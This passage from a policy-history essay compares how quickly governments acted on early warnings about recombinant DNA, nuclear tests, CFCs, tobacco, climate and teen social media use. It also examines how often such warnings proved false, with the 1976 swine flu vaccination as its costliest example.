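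This study is probably the best causal evidence, but it covers college students who used an early version of Facebook on computers, before it had a news feed. It came out in 2022, about sixteen years after the last of those colleges joined.

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks felt slightly better than those who stayed off for only one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Few good experiments of this kind have involved anyone under 18.

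A rough calculation suggests that such effects could account for only a small part of the rise in sadness. Suppose girls' mental health follows a bell curve, and the 36 percent at the bottom report persistent sadness. If the whole curve moved down by 0.085 standard deviations, the figure would rise to about 39 percent. For the figure to reach 57 percent, the curve would have to move down by more than half a standard deviation, about six times as far.

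### Haidt and the critics

Haidt, who teaches at New York University, argues in *The Anxious Generation* that the small effects are misleading. Teenagers' mental health worsened in several rich countries in the early 2010s, just as their social lives moved onto smartphones. Girls, who spend more time on social media than boys, seemed to suffer more. In Haidt's account, phones harm even teenagers who use them little, because phones cut into sleep and leave fewer friends to meet in person. An experiment that takes one person off Instagram while everyone else stays on cannot measure the benefit of the whole group leaving.

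Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence of such a trap among American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave. Many were using a product they would have preferred didn't exist.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* and rejected its main claim. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he described and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". In studies that followed the same teenagers over time, those who already had problems often went on to use social media more. Odgers also worries that blaming phones will draw attention away from poverty, violence and the shortage of mental health care. At the end of 2023, a committee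 of the US National Academies had also found too little evidence to say that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

Haidt's point about groups is a good one, but Facebook reached whole campuses at once, so the college study should have captured much of the group effect, and the harm was still modest. Today's video feeds may be worse than the Facebook of 2005, but nobody has measured by how much. The evidence fits a small average harm, with serious harm to some teenagers, better than it fits the claim that social media caused most of the rise in distress. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, also find that hours of screen time are a poor guide to risk, which they connect more closely to a teenager's vulnerability, harmful content and compulsive use.

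### Laws that judges blocked

The first American rule that affected children's use of social media was older than the platforms. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking users for their date of birth, and many children lied. Ed Markey, who sponsored the law in Congress, had wanted a limit of 16.

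Britain made the first broad rule about design. From September 2021 its data protection regulator could fine services that failed to give children's accounts high privacy settings by default. This was about four years after Twenge's article and ten years after the pediatricians' warning of 2011.

In March 2023 Utah became the first US state to pass a law requiring parents' consent for teenagers' social media accounts. Arkansas, Ohio and others followed, while California tried to regulate the design of platforms. Federal judges blocked many of these laws, usually because the First Amendment protects minors' right to see and share lawful speech. The Supreme Court had struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children for the same reason in 2011. But in November 2025 an appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on accounts for children under 14 while the case continued. In Congress,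 the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the session ended without a House vote.

### The trials of 2026

Families who sued the platforms faced a different obstacle, a 1996 law known as Section 230 that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The families' lawyers therefore argued that the product itself was defective because features such as endless scrolling and constant notifications made it addictive, whatever the posts contained.

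In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. According to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The jury also found Google, which owns YouTube, liable. TikTok and Snap, which runs Snapchat, had settled before the trial. The same month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law.

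MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed a few days later, so the award is not final. Meta takes in more than $6 million every hour, but it faces thousands of similar claims.

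The verdict did not settle the scientific dispute, because the jurors had to decide whether the design of two products had harmed one person. The design could have harmed that person even if it does little harm to the average teenager.

In the United States, state legislatures acted before the courts, and the courts acted before Congress. Judges then blocked much of what the states had passed. Juries could still penalise addictive design because the families who sued avoided asking for restrictions on speech. Legislatures abroad also acted before American courts. Australia's parliament passed its age limit sixteen months before the Los Angeles verdict.

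### How Australia set a minimum age

The Australian law began with Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife had read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it. In 2024 he asked a former chief justice to draft a state law. The federal government then took over the idea, with support from a newspaper campaign and a group of parents. More than 140 academics and child welfare experts signed an open letter opposing a ban as too blunt, but Parliament passed the law on 29 November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it.

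The government relied on more than studies of depression. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal eClinicalMedicine, cites an official study of Australians aged 10 to 15. About 70 percent of those on social media had seen harmful content, and about 14 percent had experienced grooming behaviour. Researchers disagree much less about whether these things happen than about whether social media causes depression.

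Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that fails to do so can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty, and a child can still watch videos without logging in.

### The first results

In the first weeks, companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts they identified as belonging to children under 16, according to eSafety (2026), the Australian regulator. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of those accounts were probably duplicates or no longer in use.

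Surveys of children show a much smaller change. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the regulator eSafety, compared the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the rule and about three months after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
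| Had used Pinterest, which the rule did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Had parents who did not know about their recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Children also used messaging services and online games more often. Most reported little or no change in their well-being.

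Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 teenagers and found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), some used fake accounts or an account borrowed from a friend or relative. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. The ban may therefore have prevented a small increase in use among the younger group, but the sample is too small to be confident.

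So far, too few children have left social media for these results to show whether keeping them off it improves their mental health. If each child who stopped using the platforms felt better by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly what Allcott's team found in adults, the 4.4 percentage point fall in use in eSafety's sample would have raised average well-being by less than 0.005 standard deviations. That is too small a change for a survey of 803 children to detect. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study that treats the law as a natural experiment, but it too depends on how many children leave.

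The fall in the number of children who think everyone their age is on social media may matter more. If Haidt is right about the trap, a rule can work by changing what children expect of one another, even if many break it at first. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow also fell, from 22.6 to 17.3 percent.

The regulator announced investigations of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March 2026, and in June the government said it was considering a stronger law. The High Court may also strike down the current law. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the court began hearing two challenges on 3 November. A rights group says the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. The online forum Reddit makes a similar argument, and also says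 it should not be on the list of restricted platforms.

### The countries that followed

Other governments acted before the Australian results were in. By July 2026, at least 20 countries had adopted or proposed age-based restrictions, and five had nationwide measures in force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Countries move to tighten social media rules for children*. Brazil requires platforms to link the accounts of users under 16 to their parents' accounts. In June, Britain announced plans to ban social media for children under 16. On 21 July, France became the first country in the European Union to vote for a ban for those under 15, according to Euronews' *France first in Europe to ban social media for under-15s* (2026).

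The European Commission proposed an EU-wide law in September. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports that the law would bar children under 13 from social media and give those between 13 and 15 limited accounts, with at most an hour of use a day. Unlike the Australian age limit, it would also restrict endless scrolling and night-time notifications. The largest platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children, so continued scientific uncertainty would count against them. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

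### What ended the delay

A change in the evidence explains little. The college study strengthened the case for harm in 2022, but as late as August 2026, *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) still reported that reviews of the research had found only small associations.

The leaked documents are a better explanation for the American lawsuits than for the age limits. They gave lawyers evidence of what Facebook knew and made its reassurances hard to believe everywhere. But they were mainly about the product's design, which the Australian age limit does not address, and the law came three years after the leak.

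School phone bans helped prepare the way for the age limit. Schools could impose them cheaply under powers they already had. Every Australian state had restricted phones in its public schools before parliament voted on the age limit, and politicians saw from these bans that parents would welcome a rule that applied to everyone's children at once. However, a British comparison of 30 schools, published in 2025, found no difference in pupils' mental well-being between schools with strict phone rules and those without.

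Parents seem to have mattered most, and the children who lose their accounts are too young to vote. Many parents were already worried, but few wanted their own child to be the only one without an account, so they had a reason to ask for a law instead of acting alone. In eSafety's survey, about two-thirds supported the age limit, and that share barely changed after the disappointing first months.

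Haidt's book probably affected the timing. Malinauskas himself links it directly to the Australian law, which is better evidence than we usually have of a book's influence. But Utah had already passed its law, and France had voted in 2023 to require parents' consent for users under 15, though that law never took effect. In Kingdon's terms, the book gave worried parents and politicians a ready proposal, no social media before 16. Governments could adopt it without taking anything away from adults, and the platforms would keep most of their users.

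Ministers thus took a precaution that many voters wanted, without waiting for scientists to agree. When critics pointed out that many teenagers were still online, the Australian government compared the rule to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers often break those laws too, and few people see that as a reason to repeal them. But researchers know far more about the effects of alcohol on 14-year-olds than about the effects of Instagram.

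## Across the six cases, was it timing that mattered?

Binding rules on recombinant DNA, then used only in laboratories, came two years after the Berg letter. Britain began to regulate the design of social media for children four years after Jean Twenge's article, although most American teenagers already used social media when the article appeared. If warnings succeeded mainly because they came early, we would expect a much bigger difference between these two delays.

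For each of the six cases, the table shows the time from the first credible public warning to the first binding national or international rule. It therefore leaves out state laws and the Franck Report, which was secret.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | CFCs | Tobacco | Climate | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1974 | 1954 | 1974 | 1950 | 1965 | 2017 |
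| Stage at that time | Laboratory | First use of hydrogen bombs | Mass use | Entrenched use | Entrenched use | Entrenched use |
| Evidence at that time | Theory | People sick from one test, disputed estimates for everyone else | Theory and laboratory chemistry | Studies of hospital patients | Theory and measurements of the air | Surveys |
| Industry | None yet | Three governments | A few chemical makers, many users | A few large companies | Most of the economy | A few very large companies |
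| Substitute | Weakened bacteria | Underground tests | Cheap for spray cans, scarce for refrigerators | None that was safe | Few until solar power became cheap | Partial, such as messaging |
| Focusing event | None | Castle Bravo, 1954 | Ozone hole, 1985 | None | Heat and drought, 1988 | Leaked documents, 2021 |
| First binding rule | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Test ban treaty, 1963 | US spray-can ban, 1978 | US packet label, 1965 | Finnish carbon tax, 1990 | British design code, 2021 |
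| Lag in years | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 | 25 | 4 |
| Effect on harm | Probably small, as the main danger was not real | Ended most tests in the atmosphere | Very large after 1987 | Small at first, large after decades | Slower growth in emissions | Not yet known |

Some entries are debatable. For example, Susan Greenfield and the American pediatricians warned about social media before Twenge did, but they had so little evidence that it is hard to call their warnings credible.

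### How the dates change the lag

The lag for CFCs depends on which response is counted. Oregon passed a ban on CFC sprays one year after Molina and Rowland's paper, the national ban took four years, and the Montreal Protocol took thirteen. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) reports that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals stayed level from 1975 to 1984, because producers made up for falling spray-can sales by promoting new uses in electronics and aerospace. Emissions then rose quickly until governments signed the treaty. The consumer boycott and the spray-can ban together stopped growth for about a decade, but emissions did not fall until after the treaty.

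The starting date matters just as much, because counting from the last prominent warning before a law makes governments look quick. Finland's carbon tax came 25 years after the report to President Johnson, 11 years after Charney's and only 2 years after Hansen's testimony. The American label law came 15 years after the studies of 1950 but one year after the Surgeon General's report.

Comparing national rules and treaties separately is fairer, because a treaty needs the consent of governments that may be rivals. National rules took 2 years for recombinant DNA, 4 for CFCs and social media, 15 for tobacco and 25 for climate. The first treaties that required limits took 9 years for nuclear tests, 13 for CFCs, 32 for climate (the Kyoto Protocol) and 53 for tobacco. In both lists, the lag tends to be longer when the warning came at a later stage of development, with social media the only clear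 exception.

### An early stage

Recombinant DNA fits this explanation best, because only a few hundred researchers had to agree and they gave up little. Social media counts against it, because Britain and then Australia acted within about eight years even though the platforms were rich and nearly every teenager used them.

A small field can sometimes restrain itself without government intervention. The two most successful examples are Szilard's campaign to keep fission papers secret and the recombinant DNA moratorium. In both, respected scientists supported the restraint and journals helped. Companies that make DNA to order later agreed to screen their customers, when four companies held about 80 percent of the market and large drug companies were pressing for screening. Biology journals had less success when they tried to keep dangerous research out of print after the anthrax attacks of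 2001. Similar efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology failed.

Although the physicists were few, they agreed to hold back papers only as war made a German bomb a serious possibility. Enrico Fermi was reluctant to suppress a result on carbon that would have helped anyone building a reactor. Fear of a clumsy law helped produce agreement at Asilomar, but Szilard had no such threat to help him persuade the physicists.

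Early rules can also be bad ones. In 1865 Britain required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited its speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a study in the Washington University Law Review, describes how the same law applied to the one-ton motor cars that inventors built in the 1880s and 1890s. Railways and the owners of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied for the restrictions. Acting early made the law easier to pass, because motor vehicles still had few owners to defend them, but the law protected existing businesses as well as pedestrians. Parliament did not exempt light cars until 1896.

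People also can't always choose to give a warning early. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what might happen but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where they don't know what might happen. It classes the damage from CFCs before 1974 as a case of ignorance. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs for some forty years before anyone could give a well-founded warning. The link between smoking and lung cancer also became clear only after millions of people had smoked for decades, whereas scientists could imagine the danger of a modified gut bacterium before making one.

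### Strong evidence or a visible event

Strong evidence did not always lead governments to act quickly, and tobacco is the clearest example. Health officials in Britain and the United States accepted in 1957 that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress took eight more years to require a warning label on cigarette packs. Recombinant DNA had the weakest evidence of the six cases and the shortest lag.

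A visible event is a better explanation. It fits the Montreal Protocol best, since governments agreed on limits 28 months after learning of the ozone hole. But no such event preceded the American spray-can ban or the recombinant DNA rules, and the test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo made headlines around the world.

American steamboat laws followed disasters just as unevenly. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or disappeared. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law ten weeks later. In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay* near New York, and Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later. In April 1865 an explosion on the *Sultana* killed more than 1,700 people, the worst maritime disaster in the country's history, but Congress waited almost six years to create a national inspection service.

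The number of deaths did not determine how quickly a response came. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* suggests that the *Henry Clay* became national news because it sank so close to a city and carried many wealthy and prominent passengers. By contrast, most of the *Sultana*'s passengers were soldiers who had just left Confederate prison camps.

Speed did not make the laws effective either. The 1838 law told inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and local judges who knew little about steam engines chose the inspectors. The *Henry Clay* had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and an inspector had probably approved the ship.

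People may restrict a technology after an event that did not involve it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) catalogues twelve kinds of event that increased concern about a technology and rates each for harm and for relevance to the danger. It gives mad cow disease a low relevance rating for genetically modified crops. British cattle caught the disease from feed made of meat and bone, and some people who ate infected beef later died of a related brain disease. Although none of this involved genetic modification, opposition to modified crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. Supermarkets removed modified foods, and national bans led to an unofficial moratorium across the European Union.

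Trust is the most plausible link. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, so people had reason to doubt the next official assurance about food. However, AI Impacts lists the same rise in opposition as a result of the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which became public in 1997. We can't separate the two effects.

In other cases in the catalogue, the response was out of proportion to the harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused too little harm to measure, but it reinforced a tightening of safety rules, and American companies began no new nuclear plants for decades. They had already cancelled many plants before the accident, so the accident cannot be the only cause. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, but by late 2023 the suspicion that it had come from a laboratory had led to no significant change in policy.

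AI Impacts admits that it checked some entries only lightly, and at least one overstates an event's effect. That entry lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole, but governments signed the convention two months before the hole became news.

### Cheap substitutes

CFCs provide the best test of this explanation. American companies gave them up quickly in spray cans, where there was a cheap substitute, but not in refrigerators, where there wasn't. The warning, the scientists, the government and the year were the same for both, so none of these can explain the difference. The nuclear powers likewise gave up testing in the atmosphere, for which underground testing was a substitute, but kept testing underground.

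Social media is evidence against the idea that action depends on having a cheap substitute. Australia passed its age limit even though a 14-year-old who loses an Instagram account cannot easily find the same friends and videos elsewhere. A cheap substitute also does not guarantee action, since European companies kept using CFCs in spray cans for years after they could have switched.

The shortage of substitutes explains part of the delay over climate. Transport, farming, heating and electricity all depend on fossil fuels, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out. Andersen and colleagues count about 240 applications of ozone-depleting chemicals, more than the few modest industrial uses that the Legal Planet article attributes to CFCs, but no country needed most of those products as badly as it needed fuel.

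Government action can also come first and lead to substitutes, as it did with the later CFC replacements and with solar panels. A warning that comes before a good substitute exists may still succeed if it persuades someone to pay for developing one.

### Who pays

The social media age limits fit this explanation best, because they mainly burden people too young to vote. A carbon tax is at the other extreme, because it raises costs for everyone who drives or heats a home.

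The scientists who asked for the recombinant DNA moratorium had to stop their own experiments, so the case does not fit a simple version of the explanation, in which people resist whatever requires them to give something up. But the pause was short and covered few experiments.

Companies may stop opposing regulation when someone else will pay for it. After Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants, the largest American meatpackers at first opposed federal inspection. They came to support it as a way to win back customers, once Congress agreed that taxpayers would cover the cost. Complying was still a burden for smaller competitors. DuPont similarly came to support limits on CFCs 80 years later, when it expected customers to pay for its substitutes.

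Legal Planet adds that the makers of CFCs also sold other chemicals, while many large energy companies sell almost nothing but fossil fuels. A company with other products can survive a ban on one of them and may even profit from it. A strict enough rule on fossil fuels would put those energy companies out of business, so they have a strong reason to keep fighting.

The burden of inaction can fall on people with little power. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle*, written by campaigners against asbestos, argues that the victims bore the illness and its financial cost, while taxpayers paid for the pollution. Asbestos companies did not have to weigh those burdens against their profits.

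### Warnings as preparation

Kingdon's account implies that a warning can seem to fail for ten years and still have an effect, by starting the measurements, institutions and proposals that governments use after a later event. If so, we would expect governments to respond faster and better to an event when they have already made these preparations.

Four of the events roughly fit that prediction. Diplomats had a draft test ban before the Cuban missile crisis and a framework convention before the ozone hole was reported, and in both cases a treaty with real limits soon followed. But there was no accepted way to verify a halt to testing after Castle Bravo, which led to years of talks. Nobody had a remedy ready after the Surgeon General's report of 1964 either, and it led only to a weak warning label.

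The CFC case is the strongest, because we can trace much of the preparation to the 1974 warning. By early 1975 the US government had set up a task force of 14 agencies to study the threat to the stratosphere, according to Capital Chemist, a chemists' magazine. The nuclear case is weaker. Public alarm about fallout kept the test ban on the agenda, but diplomats also wanted a ban for military and political reasons.

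The climate case supports only half of the idea. Early warnings led to better measurements, the IPCC and a framework treaty, but no later event has led governments to agree on a treaty with strong penalties. AI Impacts finds mixed evidence that extreme weather makes people more worried about climate change, and its effect on policy is even less clear. The recombinant DNA case doesn't test the idea, because the scientists acted at once and needed no later event. The earliest warnings about social media were mostly about predators and did little to prepare for the age limits.

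Researchers do not always respond to a warning by studying the danger. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency listed 13 widely produced chemicals that lacked basic data on their hazards and on people's exposure to them. In *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, Grandjean found only 352 mentions of these chemicals in 78 scientific journals between 2000 and 2009, and none for five of the 13. Lead, whose dangers were already well known, had 8,926. The numbers for the listed chemicals had barely changed by 2011.

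The agency asked for data without claiming that the chemicals were dangerous, so its list was weaker than a true warning. Still, it is a useful contrast to the warnings by Berg and Revelle, who were asking for research in their own fields. A warning is more likely to start research if the people who hear it already want to do the work, or if someone offers to pay them.

Preparation can also help people whose fears have little to do with the event. Opponents of genetically modified crops were already asking supermarkets and governments to reject them when mad cow disease destroyed trust in food officials. They could use that loss of trust even though the disease had no bearing on whether their warning was correct.

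### Why correct warnings were missed

The European Environment Agency has published the largest collection of missed warnings. The first volume contains 14 case studies, and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), adds cases such as leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and a pesticide that made workers sterile. The agency says responses were delayed because the problems were new and difficult, officials evaluated the information poorly, leading companies and scientists opposed action, and institutions preferred the status quo and the short term.

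A lack of evidence was often not the main obstacle. Grandjean quotes the first volume's judgement that an "absence of political will" seemed even more important than a shortage of trusted information. In nearly all the cases that Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode reviewed for the European Environment Agency, companies thought it would be profitable to carry on. Tobacco after 1957 fits this account closely.

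The agency describes scientists who lost funding, received legal threats or had to stop publishing because they gave warnings. It also reports some evidence that young researchers avoid controversial subjects as a result. The Berg letter's signatories faced much less of this risk because they were among the most powerful people in their field.

Changes to a product can also cause delay, especially when they happen quickly. By the time researchers have good evidence of harm, the manufacturer may have altered the product and can say that the new version is safe. Cigarette companies did this deliberately with filters. Social media companies got the same result without a deliberate strategy. The best causal study of Facebook, for instance, measured a version that had disappeared long before the study came out. People who wait for strong evidence about such a product may only ever get it for an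 older version.

The agency concludes that governments should act on weaker evidence than scientists normally require to establish a cause. Its cases show that delay can do great harm, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often early action would be a mistake. The agency chose them on the advice of its editors, its scientific committee and outside experts, and in most of them a correct warning went unheeded. Even if companies opposed nine out of ten of these warnings, we couldn't tell whether their opposition caused the failures without knowing how often companies also opposed warnings that succeeded. CFC makers, for instance, fought hard in 1975 and still lost the spray-can market.

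### What six famous cases cannot settle

In the six cases, too, the possible causes tend to occur together. A technology still in the laboratory usually has no rich industry behind it, few users who would miss it and no voters who depend on it. If warnings at this stage do well, we can't tell which of these advantages is responsible. Even if we reduce each of the four explanations to a yes-or-no question, there are 16 combinations of answers, and six cases can cover at most six of them.

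Comparisons within one case, such as spray cans with refrigerators or American companies with European ones, are more reliable because they hold more things constant. In both comparisons the warning came at the same time but the results differed, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. But both come from the CFC dispute, which may be unusual. In the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) calls that experience "remarkably particular."

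The most serious problem is that we know about these cases because they became famous. Suppose scientists gave 200 warnings at the laboratory stage and 200 at the stage of mass use, and ten in each group led to rules. The success rate would be 5 percent in both groups, so timing would have made no difference. But suppose historians remember every warning that led to a rule, and also 50 ignored warnings about mass-use products, because those products killed many people. They forget the ignored laboratory warnings, because nobody built the technology or it proved harmless. They would then count ten successes among ten early warnings and ten among 60 later ones, and conclude that early warnings are six times as likely to succeed.

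Nobody knows how strong this bias is, because forgotten warnings are hard to count. Few people would now remember the 1992 warning about mirror life if 38 scientists had not given a similar one in 2024.

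## How often are early warnings false, and is it worth waiting for better evidence?

People who study missed warnings start with disasters, so they see few warnings that turned out to be wrong. If most early warnings are false, acting on them would repeatedly lead to unnecessary protection, and people might do better to wait for stronger evidence before warning the public. Critics of precaution have argued this for decades and compiled long lists of needless scares.

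### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. The second volume therefore includes a systematic search for such cases by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which builds on a 2007 paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. Hansen and Tickner searched the writings of critics of precaution for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged false alarms.

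Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. First, authorities had to have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban or a warning label; deciding to do more research did not count. Second, later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took that phrase from a scale used by climate scientists, where it means at least 67 percent confidence.

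For each case, they first consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, and then scientific journals. They did not accept a case as a false positive if expert panels disagreed and nobody could explain why. The table gives the totals from their list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists disagree or know too little | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
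| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Authorities regulated a risk that did not exist as feared | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not cause bladder cancer in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no new uses until the early 1980s, when reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a disease called southern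 corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest, as it had the year before. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The fourth case was a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. They also think the four false positives did some good. For instance, saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners, and doubts about it gave them a reason to try.

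### Why four in 88 is not an error rate

Four cases in 88 is about 5 percent, but this is not the share of warnings that prove false. The study excludes alarms that led to no regulation. In 1998 a paper about 12 children suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case does not count as a regulatory false positive. It was still a false alarm, and it did harm even without regulation, because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

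The study also requires strong evidence before it counts an alarm as false, and scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. The 32 undecided cases may therefore include many false alarms that nobody will be able to prove false.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to the other large group as well. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the 2007 paper called risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they publish the full list so that anyone can try.

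The share of false alarms depends heavily on how we sort the cases. If we drop the undecided cases and compare only the 28 real risks with the four false ones, one alarm in eight was false. If we also assume that all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the share rises to 15 in 43, or 35 percent.

The list is biased in the other direction by its origin, because critics chose these cases believing the alarms were baseless. More than a quarter of the entries cite a single work, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Such a list should contain more false alarms than a random sample of warnings. So many of its entries turned out to be real or undecided that there is good evidence the critics dismissed them too quickly, but this doesn't tell us how often warnings in general are wrong.

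Allan Mazur of Syracuse University had a better sample, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had collected in the 1970s. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur checked a generation later how they had turned out and found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, an error rate of 42 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a quarter to three-fifths. All 31 had become public issues in the United States, so the figure may not apply to warnings that attracted little notice.

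Mazur also found that true warnings tended to differ from false ones from the start. A warning that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution was more than twice as likely to be true as one from an official or a campaigner. Warnings were also more likely to be true when there were few other health scares at the time. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* was an exception, since she was writing as a journalist and citizen at a time of many other alarms.

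### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

The best documented example of a costly false alarm is the swine flu case, although it concerns a natural disease rather than a technology. In January 1976 several soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught influenza, and one died after a forced march. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. It had spread to more than 200 recruits. Most were only mildly ill, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by a senior health official of the time, and investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns.

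The warning fitted what experts believed about influenza. They expected a major epidemic about every eleven years, and the last had come in 1968. As far as they knew, every new strain had caused one. On 13 March the CDC advised the government to buy enough vaccine for everyone, arguing that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

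One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. Only production was urgent, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and could not resume for months if they slaughtered their roosters as usual at the end of the season. But the CDC's director, David Sencer, feared that stored vaccine would reach people too late. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before a pandemic hit the country.

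The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. By mid-December swine flu had not reappeared anywhere in the world, but the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The syndrome was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which would mean about 450 cases. The same paper gives a death rate of 3 to 10 percent for the syndrome, so the vaccine may have killed between 14 and 45 people.

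The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme, and states and cities spent another $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Settlements and legal costs probably came to another $100 million, for a total of roughly $225 million.

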